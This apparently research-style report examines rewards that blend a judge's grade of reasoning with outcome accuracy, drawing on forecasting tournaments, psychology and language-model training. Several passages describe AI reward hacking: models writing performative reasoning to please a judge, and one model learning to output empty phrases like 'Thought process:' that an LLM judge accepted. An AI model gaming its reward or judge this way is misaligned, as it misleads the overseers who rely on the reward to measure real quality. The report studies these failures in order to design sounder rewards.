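# Mixing judged reasoning quality with outcome accuracy in a single reward

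## What a blended reward is and why people use one

A blended reward combines a grade for someone's reasoning with a measure of how accurate the resulting answer or forecast was. School exams do this when they give marks for working as well as for the right answer. Forecasting tournaments, prize contests and the training of language models use more formal versions. Designers add the grade because accuracy alone is often a slow and noisy guide to good thinking. But anyone graded by a judge has a reason to please the judge, which may do nothing for accuracy.

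Every scheme of this kind has an agent, which can be a person or an AI model. The agent receives a question and gives an answer, or a probability if the question is about the future. It also produces visible reasoning, such as the rationale a forecaster writes beside a forecast or the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. A judge reads that reasoning and grades it. The judge can be a person, a panel or a second language model, which researchers call an LLM judge (LLM for large language model). The grade is the judged score, J. Comparing the agent's answer with the result, whether a known correct answer or an event in the world, gives the outcome score, S. The simplest blended reward is a weighted average of the two:

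R = w·J + (1 − w)·S

The weight w is the judged score's share of the reward, from 0 (accuracy only) to 1 (judged score only). The formula makes sense only if higher is better for both scores and their scales are comparable, such as 0 for the worst and 1 for the best.

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) used this formula with w = 0.3 to train a small language model on mathematics and the use of software tools. An LLM judge graded each intermediate goal from 0 to 3 against a checklist for that type of step, and J was the average grade. The score for the final answer made up the other 0.7. J can also combine several qualities. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), correctness is scored 1 or 0, while an LLM judge grades whether the response uses valid steps, checks its answer, is clear and avoids dead ends. Among human forecasters, an experiment in the Good Judgment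 Project, a large geopolitical tournament, gave reasoning and accuracy equal weight. The Water Supply Forecast Rodeo, a prize contest on river flows, combined measured skill with judges' marks.

Blended rewards are used to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to the same question, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which the program subtracts the average reward for that group of answers from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so only differences within the group matter. Suppose two of four sampled answers are correct and the reward depends on correctness alone. Training then reinforces both correct answers equally, even if one rests on a valid derivation and the other on nonsense.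 Adding a judged score for reasoning quality can give the answer with the valid derivation a higher reward.

### Scoring a forecast

For a mathematics problem, S can be 1 or 0. A probability needs a finer measure, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 otherwise. A lower Brier score is better, so a blended reward needs something like S = 1 − Brier.

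Studies calculate the Brier score in two ways. Some add the squared errors for both options, "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure and gives a range from 0 to 2. Others count only one option, which gives a range from 0 to 1. In this report, "Brier score" means the 0-to-1 version, and any figures on the 0-to-2 scale are marked. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses the one-option version with a minus sign, so higher is better and a forecast of 0.5 always scores −0.25.

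The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. If they report 0.7, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.9 worsens it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, reporting r while believing p adds (r − p)² to the expected score. By contrast, if the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and result, the same person would do best by reporting 1.0, with an expected penalty of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for the honest report.

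Adding a judge's grade to the reward reduces the effect of luck. Suppose the forecast is 0.7, the rationale earns a grade of 0.8, and the weight w on that grade is 0.3. The accuracy score is 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not, so the reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.877 in the first case and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.597 in the second. The forecaster did the same work in both cases, so the gap of 0.28 is luck. With accuracy alone, the gap would have been 0.40.

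### Why add a judge

Scores based on outcomes are noisy. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that even if a forecaster's 70% is exactly right, the event fails to happen about three times in ten. By MacKay's calculation, the less skilled of two forecasters still scores better about 16% of the time after 100 questions, and about 2% of the time after 400. A simple case gives nearly the same figures. Suppose every event is a coin toss, and one forecaster always reports 0.5 while another always reports 0.6. The second is worse by only 0.01 per question on average, but on any single question the gap is 0.09 in their favour or 0.11 against them. Over 100 questions they come out ahead whenever more than 55 of the events happen, which is not rare. The problem is much worse in contests with few questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting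 Platforms* (2021) considers prizes for the top three of 200 forecasters on 10 questions, where the winners may owe as much to luck as to skill. A grade for reasoning does not depend on how any one event turns out, so including it can make the total reward less noisy, provided the judge's grades are not even noisier than the outcomes.

Results also arrive late. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, writing in Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from lucky guesses, and recalls that the project took nine months to get through enough of them. Xu and colleagues note that a model training on yes-or-no events waits a long time for one number per event, which gives little information about which search or reasoning step helped. A judge can grade the reasoning the same day. In the meantime, organisers can also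 score a forecast against a large crowd's average forecast or a market price, though a market price carries its traders' mistakes into the reward.

A right answer can rest on bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined correct solutions from a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers, and sorted the unsound ones into six types. In one type, an invalid method happens to give the right value, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. In another, which they call a miracle step, the model writes several confused lines and then gives the correct value without deriving it. They suspect the model is recalling these answers from memory. When they made it answer with no working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63%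 for the other unsound solutions. A reward for correct answers alone strengthens such shortcuts as much as it strengthens real derivations. Ye and colleagues put this into a formula. If a model reasons validly with probability α, and flawed reasoning reaches the right answer with a small probability ε, the average outcome reward is about α + ε(1 − α), where the second term is the reward earned by flawed reasoning.

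The size of that term depends on the model and on what counts as a flaw. Ye and colleagues, using the language model Claude as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct answers they sampled from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied much stronger models on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and used both physicists and AI reviewers to locate errors. Of 154 correct answers, 24 contained a false step, but only 2 lacked a valid argument for the conclusion. The two studies differ in subject, reviewers and definition of an error, so they cannot show a trend. Still, the physics counts suggest that for strong models on hard problems, being "right for the wrong reasons" may be rarer than a count of errors implies.

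Explanations are useful to other people, too. A probability alone, such as 70%, gives readers nothing to check or build on, whereas a rationale may contain a fact or base rate they had missed. The text can also help readers decide whom to trust. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) reports that the wording of written justifications is enough to identify skilled forecasters and accurate predictions, and that skilled forecasters expressed more open-mindedness and more uncertainty about the future. But this correlation was found in existing text, and less skilled forecasters can learn to sound uncertain once a reward depends on it.

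### Writing for the judge

Organisational psychologists have argued for decades over the same choice in evaluating people. They call judging people on how they reason process accountability, judging them on results outcome accountability, and doing both hybrid accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) observe that most real systems are hybrids and review the case for each side. Supporters of process accountability argue that judging people on events outside their control is unfair and wasteful. Opponents reply that process accountability becomes a ritual in which employees follow the approved procedure and then use it as an excuse when things go badly.

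Controlled experiments mostly favour process accountability, which has produced better-calibrated probability judgements, for example. But Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of these experiments did not know what their evaluators regarded as good reasoning, so their safest course was to think carefully and consider several sides. In a workplace with well-known standards, people can instead give whatever account their evaluators will readily accept, a strategy psychologists call the acceptability heuristic. A forecaster or grant applicant graded on a published rubric can do the same.

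Something similar can happen to language models. Ye and colleagues warn against simply adding the score from a process reward model, a model trained to grade each step of another model's reasoning, to the outcome reward. The grader usually learns from a fixed set of examples, while the model in training keeps changing and begins to produce text unlike any of them. The grades are least reliable on this unfamiliar text, and training will reinforce whatever gets a high grade by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. In the extreme case, the model produces performative reasoning, which is visible reasoning shaped to score well with the judge and not used to reach the answer.

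### The informativeness principle

Economics has a general result, the informativeness principle, about when to add a signal to a reward. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. He concluded that the employer should also base pay on a second signal if and only if it carries information about effort that the results do not already contain. Steven Shavell published the same result independently that year, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on the work.

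Two examples show how the test works. Suppose a machine breaks down and an inspection can reveal whether the faulty part was one the repairman looks after. The inspection adds information that the breakdown alone does not provide, so the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault lay elsewhere. Now suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglars take. The size of the loss then adds no information about the precautions, so the best insurance contract has a fixed deductible. Holmström proved that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and use.

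By this reasoning, a judged score is worth including whenever the visible reasoning reveals something about the agent's work that a few noisy results do not. The principle also applies to late results. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) notes that the best pay scheme will depend on delayed information if that information is valuable. A judge's quick grade is therefore a reason to give part of the reward early, but not to drop the outcome score.

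The proof allows contracts to take any form, whereas a weighted average is one particular form. Holmström cautioned that an informative signal may not help if the parties restrict themselves to a simple class of contracts, such as linear ones. *The Performance Pay Nobel* (2016), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the linear version as a base wage plus weighted bonuses for output and a subjective evaluation. The two bonus weights can be set independently, but with weights of w and 1 − w, increasing the judge's share reduces the weight on accuracy. A later paper, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018), replaces a mathematical assumption in the original proof and gives a condition that holds more widely.

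The most important assumption for blended rewards is that the agent cannot easily fake the signal. In the 1979 model, the worker chooses only how hard to work, and the signal depends on that choice alone. But an agent that writes out its reasoning can improve the text without improving the thinking. Holmström treats this case in the same lecture. Measured performance is e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is useful work and e₂ is manipulation, and the employer values only e₁. Strong incentives on the measure then encourage both. If the two activities cost the agent e₁²/2 and e₂²/2, a payment of α per measured unit leads the agent to choose e₁ = e₂ = α. The value of the useful work minus the cost of all the effort is α − α², which is highest at α = ½, whereas the best α would be 1 if the agent could not manipulate the measure.

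## How reliable and how biased the judges of reasoning are

Judges make mistakes even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Some mistakes are random, as when a judge who is tired or dislikes one example gives a text a different grade than a colleague would. A grade is reliable if another judge would give roughly the same one. Other mistakes are systematic. If every judge on a panel gives extra marks for long answers, their grades will agree but will partly measure length. A grade is valid if it measures what it is meant to, which for a blended reward is sound reasoning or the accuracy that sound reasoning should bring.

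Reliability is easier to measure than validity, since researchers only need to give the same texts to several judges. To measure validity, they also need something to compare the grades with, such as known correct answers or the outcomes of resolved forecasts. Most of the evidence in this section is observational, meaning that researchers calculated correlations from existing rationales and grades.

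### Agreement on an intelligence rubric

US intelligence agencies have a formal rubric for reasoning. After the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring standards for written analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets out nine, including describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty properly, considering alternatives and arguing clearly. Evaluators have a 26-page guide for rating reports on each standard, mostly from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent).

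In a test at the University of Melbourne, 15 raters used a lightly edited version of this rubric to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. All the raters had marked essays before. They trained for two hours by grading sample reports and discussing their differences, then graded the 64 reports independently. The test measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, those from 0.60 are good and those from 0.75 are excellent.

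A single rater's grades had a reliability of only 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50). Averaging three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. One standard, on the use of charts and other visual material, caused much of the disagreement. Without it, three raters reached 0.76, almost the same as six raters using the full rubric (0.77). Dropping a bad criterion can therefore improve reliability as much as doubling the panel.

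The test did not show whether the rubric is valid. Afterwards, some raters complained that it encouraged box-ticking. A report could earn marks for headings that separated facts from assumptions even if it separated them badly, and one rater said a report could score highly without answering the question. In other work, the rubric's grades broadly matched those of the research team's own experts, but this too shows only that judges agree with each other. It is still unknown whether intelligence reports that score well on ICD 203 make more accurate predictions.

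### How much averaging helps

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average grade. If a single judge has reliability ρ, the average of k judges has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging judges' scores improves reliability because their random errors partly cancel out, while whatever the judges have in common remains. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.3, averaging three judges gives 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and averaging ten gives 3/3.7 = 0.81. The first two extra judges add 0.26, and the next seven together add only 0.25.

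The formula fits the ICD 203 test well. Starting from the single-rater figure of 0.366, it gives nearly the values that the researchers measured:

| Raters averaged | Measured reliability | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The prediction assumes that the judges are about equally reliable and that their random errors are independent. Judges who discuss a text before grading it may copy each other's mistakes, which makes the panel less reliable than predicted for its size.

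### Choosing the better of two rationales

Judges may find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to mark each one. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the same Melbourne research project. Teams had written 279 rationales for problems with known answers, such as logic questions, visual puzzles and working out where a photograph was taken. Judges saw two rationales for the same problem and chose the one with the better justification.

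When one of the two pieces of reasoning supported a more accurate answer, novices recruited online chose that piece 62.2% of the time. Six experts, all with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning, did so 74.4% of the time on a subset of nine problems. Pairs of novices agreed on 71% of their choices and pairs of experts on 81%, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. The median time per choice was 9 seconds for novices and 14 for experts.

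This is evidence of validity, which the ICD 203 test lacked, but it may not carry over to forecasting. The rationales included the teams' answers, so a judge who could solve the problem could pick the right one without assessing the reasoning. On one visual puzzle, which nearly every team had solved, novices chose the more accurate side 98% of the time. On a probability problem that few teams had solved, novices did so 52% of the time and experts 44%, which is no better than guessing. Judging a forecast is more like judging the probability problem, because nobody knows the answer yet.

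Length also explains some of the judges' success. Across the nine shared problems, a rationale's win rate in comparisons correlated with the accuracy of its answer at 0.41 for experts and 0.34 for novices. Word count alone correlated with accuracy at 0.27, so both groups did better than judging by length alone, though the novices only slightly.

Comparing every pair of n rationales takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 rationales. Marcoci and colleagues reduced the work with a sorting method that assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It needs about 2,000 judgements for 100 rationales, even with three novices on each comparison, and its rankings correlated at 0.91 with those from comparing every pair. With only one novice per comparison, the correlation fell to 0.58.

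### Which features go with accurate forecasts

The features of a rationale that judges reward should correlate with accuracy. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used text-analysis software to look for such features in two sets of tournament data. Two features stood out: the use of comparison classes and dialectical complexity. Using a comparison class means asking how often similar events have happened before. For example, when the question was whether North Korea would launch a missile, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last launch of that kind was in 2017, while another instead speculated about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention. Dialectical complexity means weighing considerations that point in opposite directions, which the software detects partly from words such as "however".

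Among 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament, accuracy correlated with average use of comparison classes at 0.18, with dialectical complexity at 0.20 and with word count at 0.12. In the Good Judgment Project, across 1,948 yearly records of forecasters, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. Both measures had modest correlations with accuracy, but significantly larger ones than word count in both datasets. Forecasters were poor at reporting their own use of comparison classes. In the project's fourth year, they could tick a box to say that they had used one, but the ticks correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the use that software detected in their text.

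*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* compares the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters in its sample from a public forecasting site. The accurate group wrote more (an average of 69 words and punctuation marks, against 47), quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past. A statistical model given only the text distinguished the two groups about 70% of the time.

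The same paper that found accurate forecasters expressed more uncertainty also compares each financial analyst's more accurate forecasts of company earnings with that analyst's less accurate ones. The more accurate forecasts contained less language expressing uncertainty. Both results could be true if skilled people are more cautious in general but each person is more often right when feeling sure. A rubric that rewards caution might then favour the better forecasters but also the worse forecasts by any one of them. Even between forecasters, the link between caution and accuracy is inconsistent. Tentative wording correlated with accuracy at 0.17 in one of the two datasets that Karvetski, Meinel and their co-authors used, and at 0.03 in the other.

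The largest and most recent study of this kind is *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which returned to the Good Judgment Project. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, score 55,463 forecasts with their rationales from 0 to 2 on each of sixty patterns of reasoning, such as relying on gut feeling or using statistics. They then used the known outcomes to weight each pattern in a single composite score.

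The composite correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. Much of the gap comes from luck, which partly averages out over a season. The strongest sign of an accurate forecast was a rationale that supported the stated probability, and the strongest sign of an inaccurate one was extreme confidence. Over a whole season, the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecaster was oversimplifying complicated situations.

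Forecasters who wrote longer rationales tended to be more accurate on average (a correlation of 0.24), but the length of a single rationale had almost no correlation with the accuracy of its forecast (below 0.01).

The composite was also much more useful for identifying weak rationales than for ranking good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups, from lowest to highest composite score. The average Brier score relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 from the first group to the third, by 0.01 from the fourth to the sixth, and by 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth.

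### What human judges reward

The Good Judgment Project also collected ratings from people. In its last season, forecasters on a separate platform read selected rationales and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, based on the project's training checklist, CHAMPS KNOW. They were forecasting the same questions themselves and rated the rationales before the results were in, so outcome bias could not affect their ratings. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average ratings of 5,190 rationales with GPT-4o's composite scores. They also made the comparison in a newer experiment on how teams forecast, where people had rated 42,809 rationales for how much they helped in updating their own forecasts. The figures are correlations with accuracy:

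| Data | Who judged | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | People | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Good Judgment Project | GPT-4o composite | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Team experiment | People | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Team experiment | GPT-4o composite | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Human raters did very badly on single forecasts in the first dataset but slightly better than the composite in the second. The wording of the rating question may have contributed to this difference, but the forecasters, topics and measure of accuracy also differed. The first comparison was also slightly unfair to the human raters, because they saw only the text while GPT-4o also saw the probability. They therefore could not check whether the rationale supported the probability, which was the most useful indicator. In a blended reward, the judge should see the forecast as well as the reasoning.

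Human raters strongly favored longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated with its average rating at 0.62, so length alone could account for about 38% of the variation in ratings (0.62²). In the same sample, length was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.03). The raters mostly had sensible preferences, liking facts and concrete detail and disliking gut feeling and one-sided arguments. But they gave length and a factual style far more weight than either deserved as a guide to accuracy.

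The human raters neither rewarded overconfidence nor penalized it much. Karvetski and colleagues ran two regressions on the same features, one to predict accuracy and one to predict the human ratings. Extreme confidence had the largest weight of any feature in the first, and it was negative, but its weight in the second was close to zero. Part of the reason may again be that the raters could not see the probability, since the prose beside a forecast of 99% may look less reckless than the number.

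Fluent writing can make an argument seem better than it is, though the evidence here is less direct. Of the 14 ICD 203 raters asked, eight called the rubric fairly useful for separating the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the writing, and the other six rated it lower. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, the most accurate forecasters wrote prose that was harder to read, so a judge who prefers an easy read could favour weaker forecasters. Neither result shows how much good prose raises a score. Measuring that would require showing judges the same argument in a polished and a clumsy version.

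Judges may also give higher grades to reasoning that supports what they already believe. The Good Judgment raters were at risk of this bias because they had made their own forecasts on each question before reading anyone else's rationale. They could not see the other person's probability, but they could often have guessed its direction from the text. Organisers cannot measure the size of this effect from the average ratings, which also reflect everything else the raters liked. They could estimate it by recording each judge's own forecast and checking whether grades fall as the gap between the judge's forecast and the other person's grows.

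Some judges are lenient and give everyone high marks. This does no harm if the same judges grade every participant, but otherwise it can outweigh differences in skill. Suppose two forecasters write equally good rationales, but one has a judge whose grades average 0.8 and the other has a judge whose grades average 0.6. With w = 0.3, the lenient judge gives the first forecaster an extra 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per question. In the earlier coin-toss example, skill gave the better forecaster an advantage of 0.01 per question, which shrinks to 0.007 when accuracy counts for 0.7 of the reward. The lenient judge therefore adds more than eight times as much as skill does. This advantage does not average out over many questions if each forecaster keeps the same judge.

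Studies that report only correlations can miss leniency. If one judge always grades exactly one point higher than another, their grades have a correlation of 1. The ICD 203 test avoided this by using a version of the intraclass correlation that counts differences in level as disagreement. Among pairs of Good Judgment raters, the average correlation was 0.33, but Cohen's kappa, which counts exact matches and corrects for chance, was 0.24. Leniency may explain some of that gap, though kappa also treats a near miss as a complete disagreement. Forced choice removes the problem because the judge must pick one of two rationales and cannot rate both generously.

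### Language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap. Karvetski and colleagues spent about $400 to score all 55,463 rationales on sixty patterns. The scores were also fairly consistent between models, with a kappa of 0.59 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.24 for the human raters. But the models scored specific patterns while the people rated overall usefulness, and it is easier to agree on narrow questions.

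After small changes to the instructions, GPT-4o gave the same score 82% to 95% of the time. Only 60% of its scores stayed the same when the researchers asked about each pattern separately instead of all sixty together. The researchers suspect that seeing related patterns side by side helps the model tell them apart. If scores like these are part of a reward, rewriting the judge's prompt halfway through a contest could change who wins.

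An LLM judge's ratings may also be influenced by outcomes in its training data. The Good Judgment questions closed years before GPT-4o was trained, so its ratings could partly reflect which forecasts turned out well. The team experiment used questions that resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations there were only slightly lower (0.16 and 0.46, against 0.19 and 0.51 for the Good Judgment questions), so memory of the outcomes cannot explain most of the composite's success.

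Some LLM judges have accepted answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer. Each response was only a blank space, a colon, or a phrase such as "Thought process:". On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 66% of these responses, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 under 1%. The researchers discovered the flaw when a model they were training with rewards from such a judge began to write almost nothing but these empty responses.

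These models are old, and the judges were checking answers, not grading arguments, so the rates don't show how reliable a current judge of reasoning would be. The test is still useful, and anyone can run it in an afternoon before putting a judge into a reward. A judge that fails when given the correct answer is unlikely to be safe to use without it.

Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same judge did not reliably help, which may be because voting helps only when the judge is right more often than not. If a judge accepts an empty response 70% of the time and the runs are independent, a majority of three accepts it 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences that contained no real solution, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. On the same general questions, their smaller retrained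 judge accepted almost none of the empty responses, and it still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90).

LLM judges have some biases with no exact human equivalent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias, where the judge's choice depends on which answer comes first, and self-preference bias, where a model favours its own output. Asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, exposes position bias. Self-preference is harder to handle in training, where the judge is often a version of the model it is grading. The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different model family.

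### Why averaging cannot remove a shared bias

Averaging judges' grades reduces only the errors that differ between judges. Suppose each grade is the sum of three independent parts, which are the true quality of the reasoning (variance 1), a bonus for length that every judge gives (variance 2) and the judge's own random error (variance 7). The judges share the first two parts, so a single judge has a reliability of 3/10 = 0.3, as in the Spearman–Brown example. Averaging ten judges reduces the error variance to 0.7 but leaves the shared variance at 3, which raises the reliability to 3/3.7 = 0.81.

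The correlation between the grade and true quality rises too, from √(1/10) = 0.32 with one judge to √(1/3.7) = 0.52 with ten, but it can never exceed √(1/3) = 0.58, however many judges there are. The correlation between the grade and the length bonus rises from 0.45 to 0.74, so the panel of ten mostly measures length even though it looks dependable.

The Good Judgment ratings resemble this example. The correlation between raters was 0.33 and each rationale had about 11 ratings, so the average rating has a reliability of about 0.84 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Yet the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Adding more raters of the same kind would raise that correlation to at most about 0.08 (0.07/√0.84). Luck in the outcomes keeps all such correlations low, but the GPT-4o composite's correlation was 0.23 despite the same luck.

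A larger panel also makes a shared bias easier to exploit. Suppose a paragraph of padding adds 0.1 to every judge's grade, and each judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single judge's random error may hide the bonus, but averaging ten judges reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06, which makes the benefit of padding clear after a few attempts.

Removing a shared bias requires some knowledge of what it is. To correct for leniency, organisers can subtract each judge's average grade, provided the judges receive comparable sets of texts. To correct for length, they can estimate how much of each grade the word count predicts and subtract that. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the length correction would raise the ratings' correlation with accuracy in the Good Judgment data from 0.07 to about 0.11. That is still about half the composite's 0.23.

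A panel can also combine judges with different weaknesses, such as people and language models. Karvetski and colleagues gained little from combining two language models. Averaging the scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro left the correlation for single forecasts at 0.19, and the correlation for forecasters was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for Gemini alone. Human scores and the composite scores agreed much less, with a correlation of only 0.17 on the same Good Judgment rationales, so people and models have more room to correct each other.

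The most thorough correction, which the composite itself uses, is to weight each feature by how well it has predicted past outcomes, so that length counts only as far as it predicts them. But the forecasters in that study wrote their rationales years before the composite existed, so they could not have been trying to raise their scores on it, and the weights may not hold for writers who are.

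## What happens when judges know the result

The Good Judgment raters graded rationales before anyone knew how the events would turn out. Many judges grade with the result available, such as a review panel that meets after a contest ends or an LLM judge with the correct answer in its prompt. This tends to raise grades for reasoning that led to the right answer and lower them for reasoning that didn't. The blended reward then counts the result twice, in both the outcome score and the judged score.

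### The outcome bias experiments

Outcome bias means rating the same decision higher because it turned out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it in five controlled experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Each student read the case twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. The students had all the information the doctor had, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

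Across all matched pairs, the average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They gave both versions equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the bias.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a significant bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

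The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel to address the possibility that the students had suspected the doctor of knowing more than the text revealed. Decisions were rated from −30 to 30. When a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, his decision received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the average rating was still higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

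In the fifth experiment, students imagined a classmate drawing cards for a prize they would share, first from a deck with an unknown mix of winning and losing cards, then from a deck known to have half of each. Switching decks makes sense after a loss, which suggests that the unknown deck is a bad one, but not after a win. Yet when the classmate won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and only 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

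Outcome bias may arise partly because a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a stronger reason not to have operated. Baron and Hershey found this shift when students rated the importance of arguments about doctors' decisions to operate, but not about patients' own decisions or medical tests, so it can explain only some of the bias. A judge using a rubric can still make this error, because it is easier to mark down an item such as "considered the main risks" once one of those risks has come true.

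Judges of forecasts also face hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that it was likely all along. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by telling their judges the probabilities. Nobody can tell a judge the true probability of an election result, so hindsight bias can add to outcome bias when judges evaluate election forecasts.

The replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), gave the bypass case to 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Only 44 participants said outcomes should not count, and even they showed a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated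 the importance of considering the outcome above 4 on average, so most judges may not try to ignore a result unless someone asks them to. Every participant saw an outcome, so the study can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

Professional evaluators reward luck too. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared football shots that hit the goal frame and went in with shots from similar positions that hit it and stayed out. They had more than 13,000 such shots, according to their article in The Conversation. According to a statement from the University of Technology Sydney (2019), the two groups of players did not differ significantly in average performance, but those who scored got more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The effect was larger when the goal was critical to the match and when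 the player was not yet established. This evidence is observational, though chance largely determined which shots went in, much as in a randomized experiment. Gauriot and Page call the effect a violation of the informativeness principle, since managers rewarded a signal that carried no information about skill.

### The arithmetic of double counting

Suppose a judge's grade is

J = G + c·S

where G is the merit of the reasoning and c is the leak, meaning how much the grade rises when the outcome score rises by 1. Putting this into the blended reward gives

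R = w·(G + c·S) + (1 − w)·S = w·G + (1 − w + w·c)·S

With w = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the coefficient is 0.5 on merit and 0.7 on the result. These add up to 1.2, so a stated 50/50 blend gives merit about 42% of the weight and the result about 58%.

The experiments suggest that 0.4 is high. With S = 1 for success, S = 0 for failure, and ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap of 1.1 points that Aiyer and colleagues found on a six-point range gives c = 0.18. The average gaps in Baron and Hershey's rating experiments give values of about 0.05 to 0.17. At c = 0.18, the 50/50 blend becomes 46/54. These figures come from medical cases and gambles, so c could be larger or smaller for forecasting rationales.

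Even a small leak matters if the rationales are similar in merit. Suppose merit has a standard deviation of 0.1 and half the forecasts succeed. A leak of 0.18 then adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.09, so results cause about 45% of the variance in grades meant to measure reasoning.

The leak also brings back some of the noise from luck that the judge was meant to reduce. In the earlier example of a 70% forecast with w = 0.3, adding a grade cut the gap between a lucky and an unlucky reward from 0.40 to 0.28. With c = 0.4, the gap rises to 0.33. In general, a leak of c cancels a fraction c of the noise reduction.

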